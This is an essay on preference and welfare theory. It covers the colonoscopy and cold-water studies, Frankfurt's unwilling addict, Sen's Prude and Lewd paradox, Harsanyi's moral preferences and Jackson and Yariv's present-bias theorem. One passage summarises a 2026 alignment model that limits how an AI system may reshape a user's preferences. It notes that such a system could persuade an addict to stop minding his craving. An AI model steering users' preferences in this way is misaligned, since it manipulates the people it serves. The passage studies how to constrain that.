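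The students' choice looks like a mistake, because nothing suggests they wanted the extra half-minute for its own sake. The longer colonoscopy is harder to judge, because it adds discomfort but leaves the patient with a better memory and makes a useful check-up more likely. A doctor who counted only experienced utility during the procedure would take the tube out at once and ignore these benefits, which also matter to the patient.

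Salt-starved rats approached the lever although all their memories of it were bad, so choice doesn't always follow memory. The rats were right to approach it, whereas a misleading memory probably produced the students' choice. A gap between decision utility and remembered utility therefore doesn't by itself show which of the two is wrong.

### Choosing the less happy option

People may also choose something they expect will make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?*, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones (2012) asked respondents which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose. One question compared a job paying 80,000 dollars a year, with time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night, and a job paying 140,000 dollars, with time for only six.

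Across all the scenarios, about 83 per cent of the time, respondents said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. With the two jobs, more people would take the higher salary than expected to be happier with it. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this difference, because careless mismatches would tend to fall evenly on both sides. Respondents' expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain what they chose.

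The choices in that survey were hypothetical. The same four economists later surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train, a real choice with large consequences (*Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, 2014). The students' rankings implied different trade-offs between features of a post, such as its prestige, than their expected happiness did. Their expected satisfaction with life matched their choices more closely than their expected day-to-day happiness did.

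Neither study shows whether the expectations were accurate. But the mismatches can't be explained by people overlooking their own happiness, since they had just been asked about it. Some may have been tempted by money, while others may have accepted a less pleasant life for the sake of their families or their work. We can't distinguish these motives with a survey that records only the choice and the expected happiness.

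### Deciding for someone else

Dana's friend therefore has three kinds of evidence, and each has its advocates. Many economists would go by Dana's choices. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes this as the standard view in welfare economics, which holds that people choose what they most prefer and are better off when they get it. The view is attractive because anyone can observe choices.

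Fanciullo objects that "prefer" has two meanings. Jill wants wine with dinner but drinks water, because she promised her husband to stay sober. She has what Fanciullo calls a behavioural preference for the water, because she chose it all things considered. She has what he calls a genuine preference for the wine, because that is what attracts her. We always act on our behavioural preferences, by definition, but satisfying them may do us no good. Someone who chooses ten minutes of torture over twenty is not better off for being tortured. Genuine preferences are more closely tied to welfare, but we can act against them, as when we get up for an early meeting.

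In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden defends choice without claiming that it reveals what is good for people. He argues that economists should protect people's opportunities to get whatever they may want. Nobody then has to judge whether Dana's evening was good for her. This is a strong argument against taking her phone away, but it helps much less when a friend must pick an evening for her in her absence, or a doctor must treat an unconscious patient, because the person affected can't use the opportunity.

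The friend could go by felt experience instead and book the concert. The usual objection is that people care about more than how they feel. A man may be happy because he falsely believes that his family loves him and his business is thriving, and most of us wouldn't want his life. Fanciullo answers that the man is still better off in one way than if he believed the worst. That is true, but it shows only that experience is part of what is good for a person. The objection also applies without deception, since many of the medical students would trade some happiness for other things.

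Fanciullo's view gives weight to the apparent satisfaction of genuine preferences, and the experiments on wanting raise a problem for it. He lists four typical features of a preference: it moves us to act, its satisfaction tends to please us, it directs our attention to related things, and seeing or imagining those things strengthens all these effects. A craving without enjoyment has every feature except the pleasure. Dana is drawn to her phone and doesn't check it merely out of duty. If being drawn is enough for a genuine preference, then satisfying a joyless craving makes her better off, which is hard to believe. If enjoyment is also necessary, the view comes close to judging her evening by how it feels. Fanciullo accepts that his view may overlap with hedonism here, and considers that an advantage because psychologists have made some progress in measuring pleasure.

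The remaining option is to ask what Dana would prefer if she were fully informed, reasoned well and had no weakness of will. Economists call these her latent preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on a similar idea when they recommend arranging choices so that people end up better off in their own judgment. On this approach, the cold-water students chose wrongly because most of them would presumably pick the shorter trial if they saw the table above.

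But a perfectly rational Dana might be a very different person. She might prefer string quartets, which would bore the real Dana. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed Dana would want for herself if she were about to become the real one again. She would know that the real Dana finds quartets dull, so she wouldn't choose them. His version still doesn't deal with self-sacrifice. An informed and rational person may prefer to suffer some harm in place of a friend, and satisfying that preference isn't necessarily good for her.

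A deeper doubt is whether people have latent preferences at all. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. He may know all about both foods, and about the effect of the display, and still feel more like cake when he sees it first. In that case he has made no error of reasoning, so we can't discover which food he truly prefers by correcting one. The paper concludes that economists have assumed a rational agent inside each person without psychological evidence for one.

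Defenders can limit themselves to errors that we can identify without knowing what the person truly prefers. Someone with a nut allergy who orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts has made such an error. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, would set aside choices of this kind and then rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The cafeteria customer's choices conflict, so this rule ranks neither cake nor fruit above the other. The rule doesn't claim more than his choices show, but it gives no advice to the person who arranges the counter.

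The experiments suggest also considering what prompted a choice and what the person got out of it. If Dana picks up her phone mainly when it lights up beside her, and says the next morning that she got little out of the evening, her friend has a reason to discount that choice apart from his own view of how she should live. Whether she approves of the craving is a separate question. He could also be wrong to discount a want, because a person who suddenly wants something she has always disliked may, like the rats, have a need that her past pleasures don't reflect.

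## The unwilling addict and the two readers: which preferences should count

Dana's friend judged her craving from the outside, but people also judge their own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) around this ability. In his best-known example, a man is addicted to a drug and hates being addicted. He wants to take the drug and also wants to stop taking it. Anyone can have conflicting desires like these, but he also wants his desire to stop to determine what he does.

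### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as the addict's desire for the drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt calls it a second-order volition if the person also wants that first-order desire to be his will, meaning the desire that moves him to act. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) gives the example of a man curious about addiction, who might want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting to act on it, and so has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

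Frankfurt calls someone without any second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton addict may want the drug and also want to stop, but according to Pomona College's notes on the article, he has no preference about which desire wins. The unwilling addict does have a preference, so he can say that "a force other than his own" makes him take the drug. Frankfurt thought wantons are not persons. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* describes this as a bit stipulative, since we would presumably still call an adult without such volitions a person.

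On Frankfurt's account, people have free will when the desires they act on match the ones they want to act on, and the match is not luck. Neither the unwilling addict nor the willing addict, who is glad of his craving, meets this test. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for what he does, but lacks free will because his craving only happens to be the desire he wants to act on.

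This way of settling conflicts is attractive because the addict doesn't have to weigh his craving against his wish to stop. He can follow whichever desire he wants to win, however weak it is.

### Why the higher desire should win

But second-order desires can conflict too. Suppose the addict is a musician who wants to act on his desire to quit, but who also believes that great musicians live recklessly and so wants to act on his craving. He could settle this with a third-order desire, but that may conflict with another third-order desire, and so on without end.

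Watson's objection is more fundamental, because it applies even if the levels of desire never conflict. Second-order volitions are just desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire. It doesn't explain why the addict should care more about that desire than about his craving. He could be a wanton about his second-order desires, with no preference about which of them prevails.

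Frankfurt anticipated the regress in his 1971 article. He argued that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson answered that simply refusing to consider higher levels is arbitrary. He added that if commitment is what matters, a person can commit directly to a course of action, such as staying clean, which makes the higher levels unnecessary.

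Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his account of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then compared such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same result can stop without being arbitrary if he is confident that a third attempt would agree. In a still later version, a person identifies with a desire when he is satisfied with it, meaning that he has no interest in changing his attitude. Peeters accepts that both versions stop the regress but argues that neither gives sufficient grounds for personhood.

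The comparison with a sum explains why the addict may stop reflecting, but it doesn't explain why his conclusion should count for more than his craving. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it. If his commitment is also supposed to be correct, its authority comes from the reasons that make it correct rather than from its level.

This is close to Watson's own view. He distinguishes valuing something, which means judging it good, from merely desiring it. "What I most want" can therefore mean either what I desire most strongly or what I rank highest. The addict first judges that staying clean is the course of action most worth pursuing, and he wants his desire to stay clean to win because of that judgement, so on Watson's view Frankfurt had the order of explanation backwards.

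Watson also shows that people can decide against a desire in two different ways. A celibate man may think sex valuable and still conclude that a life without it would be more fulfilling for him. He gives his desire some weight but finds it outweighed, so he loses something by abstaining. Another man thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing to be said for them. He gives them no positive weight, so in his own view he loses nothing by abstaining. Even a disowned desire can matter indirectly, because leaving it unsatisfied may hurt. But that is a reason to get rid of the desire, and Watson notes that tranquillisers or a cold shower would do this as well as satisfying it.

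A person can feel that a desire is wrong without judging it to be wrong. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage he sees no reason to continue. Watson gives this aversion to divorce no more authority than an appetite. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims that person would state in a cool moment, without self-deception. Nobody can disown all of his values at once, because he could reject some only on the basis of others.

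Watson's account answers the question of authority better than Frankfurt's, though not completely. Watson accepts that a person may have values in ultimate conflict, and he later conceded that people can wholeheartedly embrace a course of action without judging it best. An addict who says in a calm moment that he wants to stop gives us good evidence about which of his preferences should count, but we still have to ask where his judgement came from.

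### Ranking the rankings

Amartya Sen arrived at a similar idea from economics. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) complained that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen doubted that one ordering could do all this, and wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool.

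He illustrated the point with the prisoner's dilemma. Hugo and Ivan are in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 20 years. If both confess, each gets 10 years, and if neither does, each gets 2 years. Here are three ways Hugo could rank the outcomes.

| Hugo's possible ranking | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
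| Selfish | only Hugo confesses | neither confesses | both confess | only Ivan confesses |
| Assurance | neither confesses | only Hugo confesses | both confess | only Ivan confesses |
| Other-regarding | neither confesses | only Ivan confesses | only Hugo confesses | both confess |

If Hugo is selfish, he does better by confessing, whether or not Ivan does. The same is true of Ivan, so two selfish prisoners both confess and serve ten years each. With the other-regarding ranking, Hugo stays silent whatever Ivan does. If both men act as though they had that ranking, they serve two years each, which both prefer to ten even by their selfish rankings.

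To do this, they only have to act on a ranking that doesn't describe their interests. They can remain as selfish as before, so an economist who inferred their preferences from their silence would wrongly conclude that each cared about the other.

Sen therefore proposed meta-rankings, which rank the possible rankings of the same outcomes. From a moral point of view, Hugo might put the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the selfish one last. A meta-ranking contains more information than a second-order volition because it also covers the case where Hugo can't act on his first choice. If he can't bring himself to protect a man who betrays him, he may still manage to stay silent when he trusts Ivan to do the same, as he would under the assurance ranking. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) turns part of Sen's critique into formal axioms. The AI researcher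 Stuart Armstrong uses similar preferences about preferences to interpret a person's conflicting signals.

A meta-ranking still has to be made from some standpoint, such as morality or prudence. If Hugo alone acts on the other-regarding ranking, he serves 20 years while Ivan goes free. If he is prudent and can find out what Ivan will do, he might put the assurance ranking first, because under it he would confess whenever he knew Ivan would. His moral and prudential meta-rankings would then differ, and he would have to combine them. Moving up a level doesn't avoid Arrow's theorem, which applies to options of any kind, including rankings. It also creates far more possible orderings, since Dana's three options have six strict rankings, and those six have 720 strict meta-rankings.

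### Personal and moral preferences

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi gives each person two rankings of the same outcomes, one based on personal preferences and the other on moral preferences, which he had earlier called ethical. Personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends, while moral preferences give everyone's interests the same weight.

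His example is a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it, which is a personal preference. To find his moral preference, the millionaire must imagine having an equal chance of occupying each position in society, as in the impartial observer theorem. Suppose, for illustration, that capitalism gives three people utilities of 10, 2 and 0, while socialism gives each of them 5. The millionaire personally prefers capitalism because it gives him 10 rather than 5, but he morally prefers socialism because its average utility is 5, compared with 4 under capitalism.

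Moral preferences don't lead to a regress, because they rank outcomes and not other preferences. But Harsanyi says only that they guide a person's thinking in "possibly very rare" moments of impartiality, and that they may have little influence on what the person does. The millionaire can agree that socialism is morally better and still vote against it. Harsanyi's distinction explains what kind of judgement the millionaire is ignoring, but it doesn't show that ignoring it is irrational.

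The moral ranking also depends on which preferences are averaged. Harsanyi averages people's personal preferences, some of which are about other people's lives.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen showed in 1970 that such preferences can cause problems even when everyone agrees. Mr Prude and Mr Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude could read it, Lewd could read it, or nobody could read it.

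| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would read it himself "in a pinch", as Econlib puts it, to keep it from Lewd, who he thinks would enjoy it too much. Lewd would like to read it, but he would enjoy the thought of Prude having to read it even more.

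Sen's liberal principle lets each man decide about his own reading. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto condition "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". The overall ranking is therefore a cycle, and every outcome has another ranked above it.

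Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) describes a planner who respects only the two men's rights. He ranks "Lewd reads" first, "nobody reads" second and "Prude reads" third, so he gives the book to Lewd, although both men would rather he gave it to Prude.

The principle requires very little. Sen (1970) mentions the colour of your walls, and whether you sleep on your back or your belly, as matters you should be free to decide even if most people would like you to choose differently. His theorem needs only two people who can each decide between one pair of options. He showed that no rule can guarantee this while also satisfying the Pareto condition and finding a best option whatever people's preferences are.

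Several ways around Arrow's theorem don't work here. Sen doesn't assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, so giving it up, as the Borda count does, doesn't help. He doesn't require a transitive ranking either, only a best option. Cardinal utilities make no difference, because the two rights and the unanimous preference settle all three comparisons however strong the preferences are.

One reply is that the men could make a deal. Allan Gibbard suggested in 1974 that people can waive a right when using it would leave them worse off. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least, so Prude should waive his right and read it himself. But once they had made the deal, Prude would want to put the book down and Lewd would want to pick it up. Somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, and it would be odd for a liberal society to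 enforce that. There is nothing wrong with a voluntary deal, but a planner isn't entitled to impose its terms just because the men could agree to them.

Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung proved that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto condition even if people can describe and understand the same events differently. In a more recent attempt to escape the paradox, some theorists had hoped that allowing for such differences would weaken it.

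### Leaving some preferences out

The paradox depends on each man's preferences about what the other reads. Suppose we leave those out and count only each man's preferences about his own reading.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Prude, own reading only | nobody reads, Lewd reads (tied) | Prude reads |
| Lewd, own reading only | Lewd reads | nobody reads, Prude reads (tied) |

The cycle disappears, and Lewd gets the book. But both men originally preferred that Prude read the book rather than Lewd, and the filter reverses that preference in both rankings. The Pareto condition now supports Lewd reading it, which neither man would choose over Prude reading it.

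Harsanyi filters preferences twice. He first replaces the preferences shown in a person's behaviour with that person's "true" preferences, which are much like the latent preferences that Dana's friend could have tried to follow. He then excludes antisocial preferences, such as those arising from sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they are "true".

Without the second filter, maximising a weighted sum can justify terrible things. Suppose 1,000 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 500. The show would raise the total by 500 units, and a larger crowd would raise it further. Harsanyi argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that no amount of goodwill to one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. In his view, the malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with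 his whole personality", because his malicious preferences don't count.

This seems to conflict with Harsanyi's principle that a person's own preferences are the ultimate test of what is good for him. The two are compatible if the filter concerns only what others owe him. The spectators may get what they want from the show, but that gives nobody a reason to provide it. J. J. C. Smart, whom Harsanyi cites for the contrary view, imagined a universe whose only inhabitant is a sadist who takes pleasure in falsely believing that others are in torment. Smart was inclined to think this better than an empty universe. Even if he was right, the example has no victim, so it doesn't show that the spectators' pleasure should count against the man they want to see hurt.

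It is much harder to say which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to count only legitimate interests, and admits that Nelson gave no clear criterion for them. The filter for Prude and Lewd, which drops every preference about other people, would exclude far too much. Hare points out that a fully informed and clear-headed person may want above all that his children not starve after his death. The filter would drop this preference because it isn't about his own life, and ignoring it would be monstrous.

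Excluding only malicious preferences requires knowing people's motives, which a ranking doesn't reveal. Prude's ranking is the same whether he wants to keep the book from Lewd out of spite or because he believes it will harm Lewd. The spectators may say they want justice, and some of them may mean it. Whoever decides which preferences to exclude can therefore largely choose the outcome while appearing only to count preferences.

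That is a serious objection to any particular filter, but counting every preference isn't neutral either. If we count the spectators' pleasure, the victim's safety depends on the size of the crowd. Someone also has to decide who votes and which options are on the list, and those decisions can change the result as much as a filter can. We can reasonably ask planners to publish their filter before they know whom it will help, and to defend it without appealing to the outcome they want. We should be suspicious of a planner who decides that Prude's preference is malicious only after seeing the result.

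The political theorist Robert Goodin, who wrote about "laundering preferences" in 1986, distinguished filters on inputs from filters on outputs. A right is an output filter, because it leaves everyone's preferences in the count but forbids certain results. A right not to be hurt is enough to protect the spectators' victim. Rights are less useful when spite affects a decision that violates nobody's rights, as when a majority votes for a hideous statue just to annoy one resident. An input filter would discount those votes, but someone would have to examine the voters' motives.

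In 1976 Sen suggested that people could do some of the filtering themselves. Prude might prefer to read the book rather than let Lewd have it, but think that Lewd's reading is none of his business. He could then ask that only his preference about his own reading count. The rankings that count then no longer unanimously favor Prude reading the book over Lewd reading it, so the cycle disappears. Prude still has the same preferences about the book, but he also has a higher-order preference about which of them should influence the decision.

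This is the most attractive solution because nobody else has to judge his motives, but it works only if at least one of the men is tolerant. The unwilling addict makes a similar request when he asks his friends to ignore any later plea for the drug. They have good reason to agree, but less reason than Lewd has to accept Prude's restraint, because the addict is asking them to ignore a part of himself that will also suffer, while Prude gives up influence over someone else's life. The man who blames the devil for his desires makes the same request as the addict, and his friends might help him more by questioning it.

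### Measuring conflict between layers

A filter selects among people's existing preferences, but an AI system that talks to someone every day can also change what he wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limits on such changes. Their model divides each person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They cite Frankfurt for the identity layer, which includes preferences about which motives should govern one's actions.

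Their first limit concerns conflict between the layers. Let D be the amount of disagreement at a given time, which is high when the layers recommend incompatible actions. The total over a period is

J = D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight. The system may follow a plan only if J stays below a fixed tolerance. If the layers are rankings, one way to measure D is to count the pairs of options that two layers put in opposite orders. The unwilling addict has just two options, and his short-term wants and his identity rank them in opposite ways, so D is 1 each day. With γ at 0.9, three days of this give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A tolerance of 2 would rule the plan out.

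The system could reduce D to zero by helping the addict lose his craving, or by persuading him to stop minding it, which would make him Frankfurt's willing addict. Both results score the same on this measure.

Four further limits might distinguish them. First, the person must endorse the whole course of events by his final preferences, but a willing addict might well do so. Second, the system must not make his factual beliefs less accurate, which rules out lies about the drug but not an appeal to the romance of a reckless life. Third, it must keep his options open when his preferences are uncertain or in conflict, which favours recovery if addiction would narrow those options. Fourth, it must not shift his preferences too far or too fast relative to a baseline, such as minimal intervention. This limit would slow the bad change, but it could slow the cure just as much.

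Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this problem. They say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect harm such as addiction, and that the model needs further moral commitments about which changes are improvements. The model describes the addict's conflict precisely, but someone still has to decide which side of it the system should help. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiment, and they leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure disagreement and how much of it to tolerate. Anyone testing the model would have to make those decisions first.

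## A patient and an impatient voice: combining preferences over time

The unwilling addict was torn about what to do at a given moment. Preferences can also conflict over when to have things, both between people and within one person. Combining these preferences creates a new problem, because a couple or a single person can make a plan and later abandon it even though nobody's tastes have changed.

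Karin and Jonas can spend their joint savings on a short holiday now, which they each value at 10, or on a longer one next year, which they each value at 13. They differ only in patience. Economists measure patience by a discount factor, the number by which someone multiplies the value of a benefit for each period of waiting. Karin's is 0.9 a year and Jonas's is 0.5. Lena, who is single, faces the same choice and has two conflicting motives, a patient one with a discount factor of 0.9 and an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.5.

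Karin would wait, because the longer holiday is worth 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 to her today. Jonas would go now, because it is worth only 6.5 to him. Both are time consistent, meaning that they still prefer the plan they made when its date arrives. If the holidays were two and three years away, Karin would multiply both of her values by 0.81 and Jonas both of his by 0.25, so neither would change their mind.

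To decide together, they average their discount factors for each date.

| | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin, or Lena's caution | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Jonas, or Lena's eagerness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

The short holiday now is worth 10 to the couple, and the longer one a year from now is worth 0.70 × 13 = 9.1, so they go now. But suppose the short holiday is two years away and the longer one is three years away. The short one is then worth 0.53 × 10 = 5.3 and the longer one 0.427 × 13 = 5.55, so they plan to wait. Two years later they face the original choice and take the short holiday. Lena does the same if she gives her motives equal weight.

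The reversal happens because Jonas hardly cares about anything two years away. Karin's patience therefore determines most comparisons between distant dates, while Jonas's impatience has its full effect when one option is immediate. Delaying a benefit by a year from now reduces its joint value by 30 per cent, but delaying it from the second year to the third reduces that value by only 19 per cent. The couple will wait for the longer holiday whenever the loss is below 23 per cent.

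Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that every weighted sum produces it when people enjoy things equally and at least two of those with positive weight have different discount factors. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor after t years is 1/(1 + t), which gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Psychologists had already proposed this formula, called hyperbolic discounting, for individual animals and people. An economist who fits one "representative" person to a population's average behaviour may therefore find present bias even if everyone in it is time consistent.

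Individuals show the same pattern. In a 2012 presentation, Jackson and Yariv cite an experiment in which most people preferred a 100-dollar cheque today to a 200-dollar cheque in two years, but preferred 200 dollars in eight years to 100 dollars in six. This can happen even to someone without conflicting desires. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) points out that someone unsure which discount function to apply has the same aggregation problem as a group.

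### Why only a dictator is consistent

Jackson and Yariv's main theorem shows that no method of combining Karin's and Jonas's preferences will avoid the reversal unless it follows just one of them. Favouring whoever is worse off, for instance, would not avoid it.

The theorem is about streams of consumption that everyone shares. Each person values a stream by adding up the enjoyment from every period, discounted by a constant factor, and the group has its own smooth utility function. That function must satisfy unanimity, which is the Pareto condition applied to streams, and time consistency. As Jackson and Yariv define it, time consistency means that the group's ranking of two streams does not change if both are delayed by one period and given the same first period, and that periods in which the streams are the same do not affect the ranking. If no two people have the same discount factor,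 the only functions that satisfy both conditions rank streams exactly as one particular person does.

The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must use a single constant discount factor. If no member has that factor, there is always some change that every member wants and the group rejects. Suppose Karin and Jonas adopt 0.7, halfway between their own factors, and their enjoyment is proportional to what they spend. Someone offers them 47 euros more to spend this year and 100 more in two years, in return for 140 less next year.

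| Discount factor | This year | Next year | Year after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin, 0.9 | 47 | −126 | 81 | +2 |
| Jonas, 0.5 | 47 | −70 | 25 | +2 |
| Joint, 0.7 | 47 | −98 | 49 | −2 |

Jonas likes the offer because it brings some spending forward, and Karin likes it because it puts some off, but the couple would reject it if they used the joint factor. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such an offer for any joint factor that differs from every member's own, and use a similar argument to show that the group must also share the dictator's tastes. The couple could let their joint factor vary with the length of the delay, as the average in the first table does. But then, if everyone enjoys things equally, they can respect unanimity only by using a weighted sum, which brings back present bias.

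The theorem requires options that spread consumption over several periods. If each option is a single benefit on a single date, as with the two holidays, any constant factor between 0.5 and 0.9 respects unanimity. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) shows that, for such options, only the geometric mean of the individual discount factors satisfies unanimity, a form of time consistency and an independence condition together. For Karin and Jonas that is √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, so they would take the short holiday every time. Few savings decisions are this simple, however. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) finds that dictatorship again follows, even for single benefits, if their dates are uncertain and the group must maximise expected discounted utility, although a wider class of preferences avoids it.

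Voting doesn't solve the problem either. Jackson and Yariv give an example in which three voters form a majority cycle, so the voter with the median discount factor doesn't always decide, as the median voter would with single-peaked preferences. Here is a version with convenient numbers.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending in each of three years | 10, 10, 10 | 11, 4, 16 | 12, 4, 13 |
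| Value to a voter with factor 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Value to a voter with factor 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| Value to a voter with factor 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each by two votes to one. The least patient voter cares only about the first year, the most patient voter cares only about the total, and the voter in between also cares about how the money is spread out.

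### Planners in the laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also asked 60 people to act as planners for groups of three. They assigned each group member a discount factor and worked out what an early or late reward would be worth to that member in cash, so no one had to wait. In one choice, the early reward paid two members 105 each, while the later one paid them 32 and 144. In a second choice, both rewards came a period later, so the earlier one paid them 21 and 95, and the later one 6 and 130. The third member got 80 in every case.

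A planner who wants the largest total picks the early reward in the first choice (210 against 176) and the later one in the second (136 against 116), which is present bias. Over several such pairs, 75 per cent of the planners were present-biased and only one was time consistent. The rest were future-biased or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third of the planners chose as if they cared only about the total, and the others as if they also disliked inequality.

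The experiment shows how people divide money among others, but it provides less evidence about how they weigh delay. Most planners saw only the final payments, so they could choose without thinking about delay, though control sessions that displayed the reward streams and discount factors gave similar results. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, raise a more basic objection: each planner made one-off choices and never had to revisit a plan partway through, so the experiment could not show whether anyone would abandon one.

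### Fixing the weights at the start

Millner and Heal apply the same objection to the theorem. They distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: today's ranking of two plans stays the same if both start a year later.
- Time invariance: next year, the couple will rank plans for the years ahead just as they rank such plans today.
- Time consistency: the plan the couple prefer today is still the one they prefer when its date arrives.

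Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Without a dictator, stationarity is impossible, so a couple whose joint preferences are time invariant cannot be time consistent. But they can be consistent if they let their joint preferences change as time passes.

To do this, Karin and Jonas average their preferences once, at the start, and keep to the resulting plan. This is equivalent to averaging again each year with different weights. After τ years, each person's weight is their starting weight multiplied by their discount factor to the power τ, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. If they start with equal weights, the weights change as follows.

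| Years since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin's weight | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.997 |
| Jonas's weight | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

At the start, the couple planned to wait if the choice came up in two years. When it does, the longer holiday is worth 0.76 × 11.7 + 0.24 × 6.5, or about 10.5, against 10 for the short one, so they now keep to their plan. But Karin gradually gains control. After ten years, Jonas is as impatient as ever but has almost no say. His weight shrinks as an inaccurate forecaster's does in Critch's plans, even though Jonas has made no mistake.

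Millner and Heal defend such weights with the story of twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved most of hers. A time-invariant planner would ignore the past and divide what remains equally, taking money from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed the money she spent. Similarly, Jonas got his way in the early years, and at the start he cared very little about the tenth year.

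Some evidence suggests that households behave like this. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Abi Adams and colleagues, who rejected a model with constant weights and a single shared discount factor but found considerable support for one in which the weights change as in the table.

Karin and Jonas could also divide their savings, so that he travels now and she travels later. Lena doesn't have this option, because any holiday she takes has to serve both of her motives. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) objects that Jackson and Yariv leave out the main tools for resolving conflicts like the couple's, because they hold people's weights constant and fix a common stream of consumption in advance.

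Lena also has no obvious starting date. The twins' arrangement began with the inheritance, and a couple's might begin when they open a joint account, but Lena has no such agreement to count from. If she counts from her first pay cheque, caution already has almost all the weight. If she starts again every morning with equal weights, she goes back to making plans and abandoning them.

### Planners, doers and successive selves

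Jackson and Yariv attribute a person's inner conflict to motives that are all present at once. Older models of self-control usually describe a conflict between present and future selves instead. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked what someone should do if she foresees that she will abandon her plans. He answered that she can either bind herself in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out.

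Suppose Lena will choose between the two holidays in two years, and someone offers her something worth 5.4 to her today in exchange for that option. If she believes she will wait for the longer holiday, the option is worth 5.55 to her and she refuses. If she foresees that she will take the short one, the option is worth 5.3 and she accepts. Economists call her naive in the first case and sophisticated in the second. If she is sophisticated, she would also give up something worth up to 0.25 to make herself wait.

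Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found evidence of naivety among members of American gyms. People who paid a monthly fee of over 70 dollars went about four times a month, so each visit cost them more than 17 dollars. With a ten-visit pass, they would have paid 10 dollars a visit. Some may have chosen the monthly fee to push themselves to go. But members who cancelled typically did so more than two months after their last visit, which fits naivety better.

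Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) compared a person to a firm. A planner cares about the person's whole life, while each period has a doer who cares only about that period. The planner can make a doer feel guilty about spending, which takes effort and spoils some of the enjoyment, or can limit how much the doer can spend. If Lena's planner always got its way, she would be time consistent, but only because the planner would be the dictator that Jackson and Yariv's theorem requires.

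The model predicts that people use rules to keep some of their money out of reach, and that they save more of a yearly bonus than of the same sum spread over their monthly pay. Thaler and Shefrin pointed to Christmas clubs, savings accounts that paid little interest and locked up people's money until December. They also cited evidence that workers with company pensions did not save less in other ways, although these workers may already have been keener on saving.

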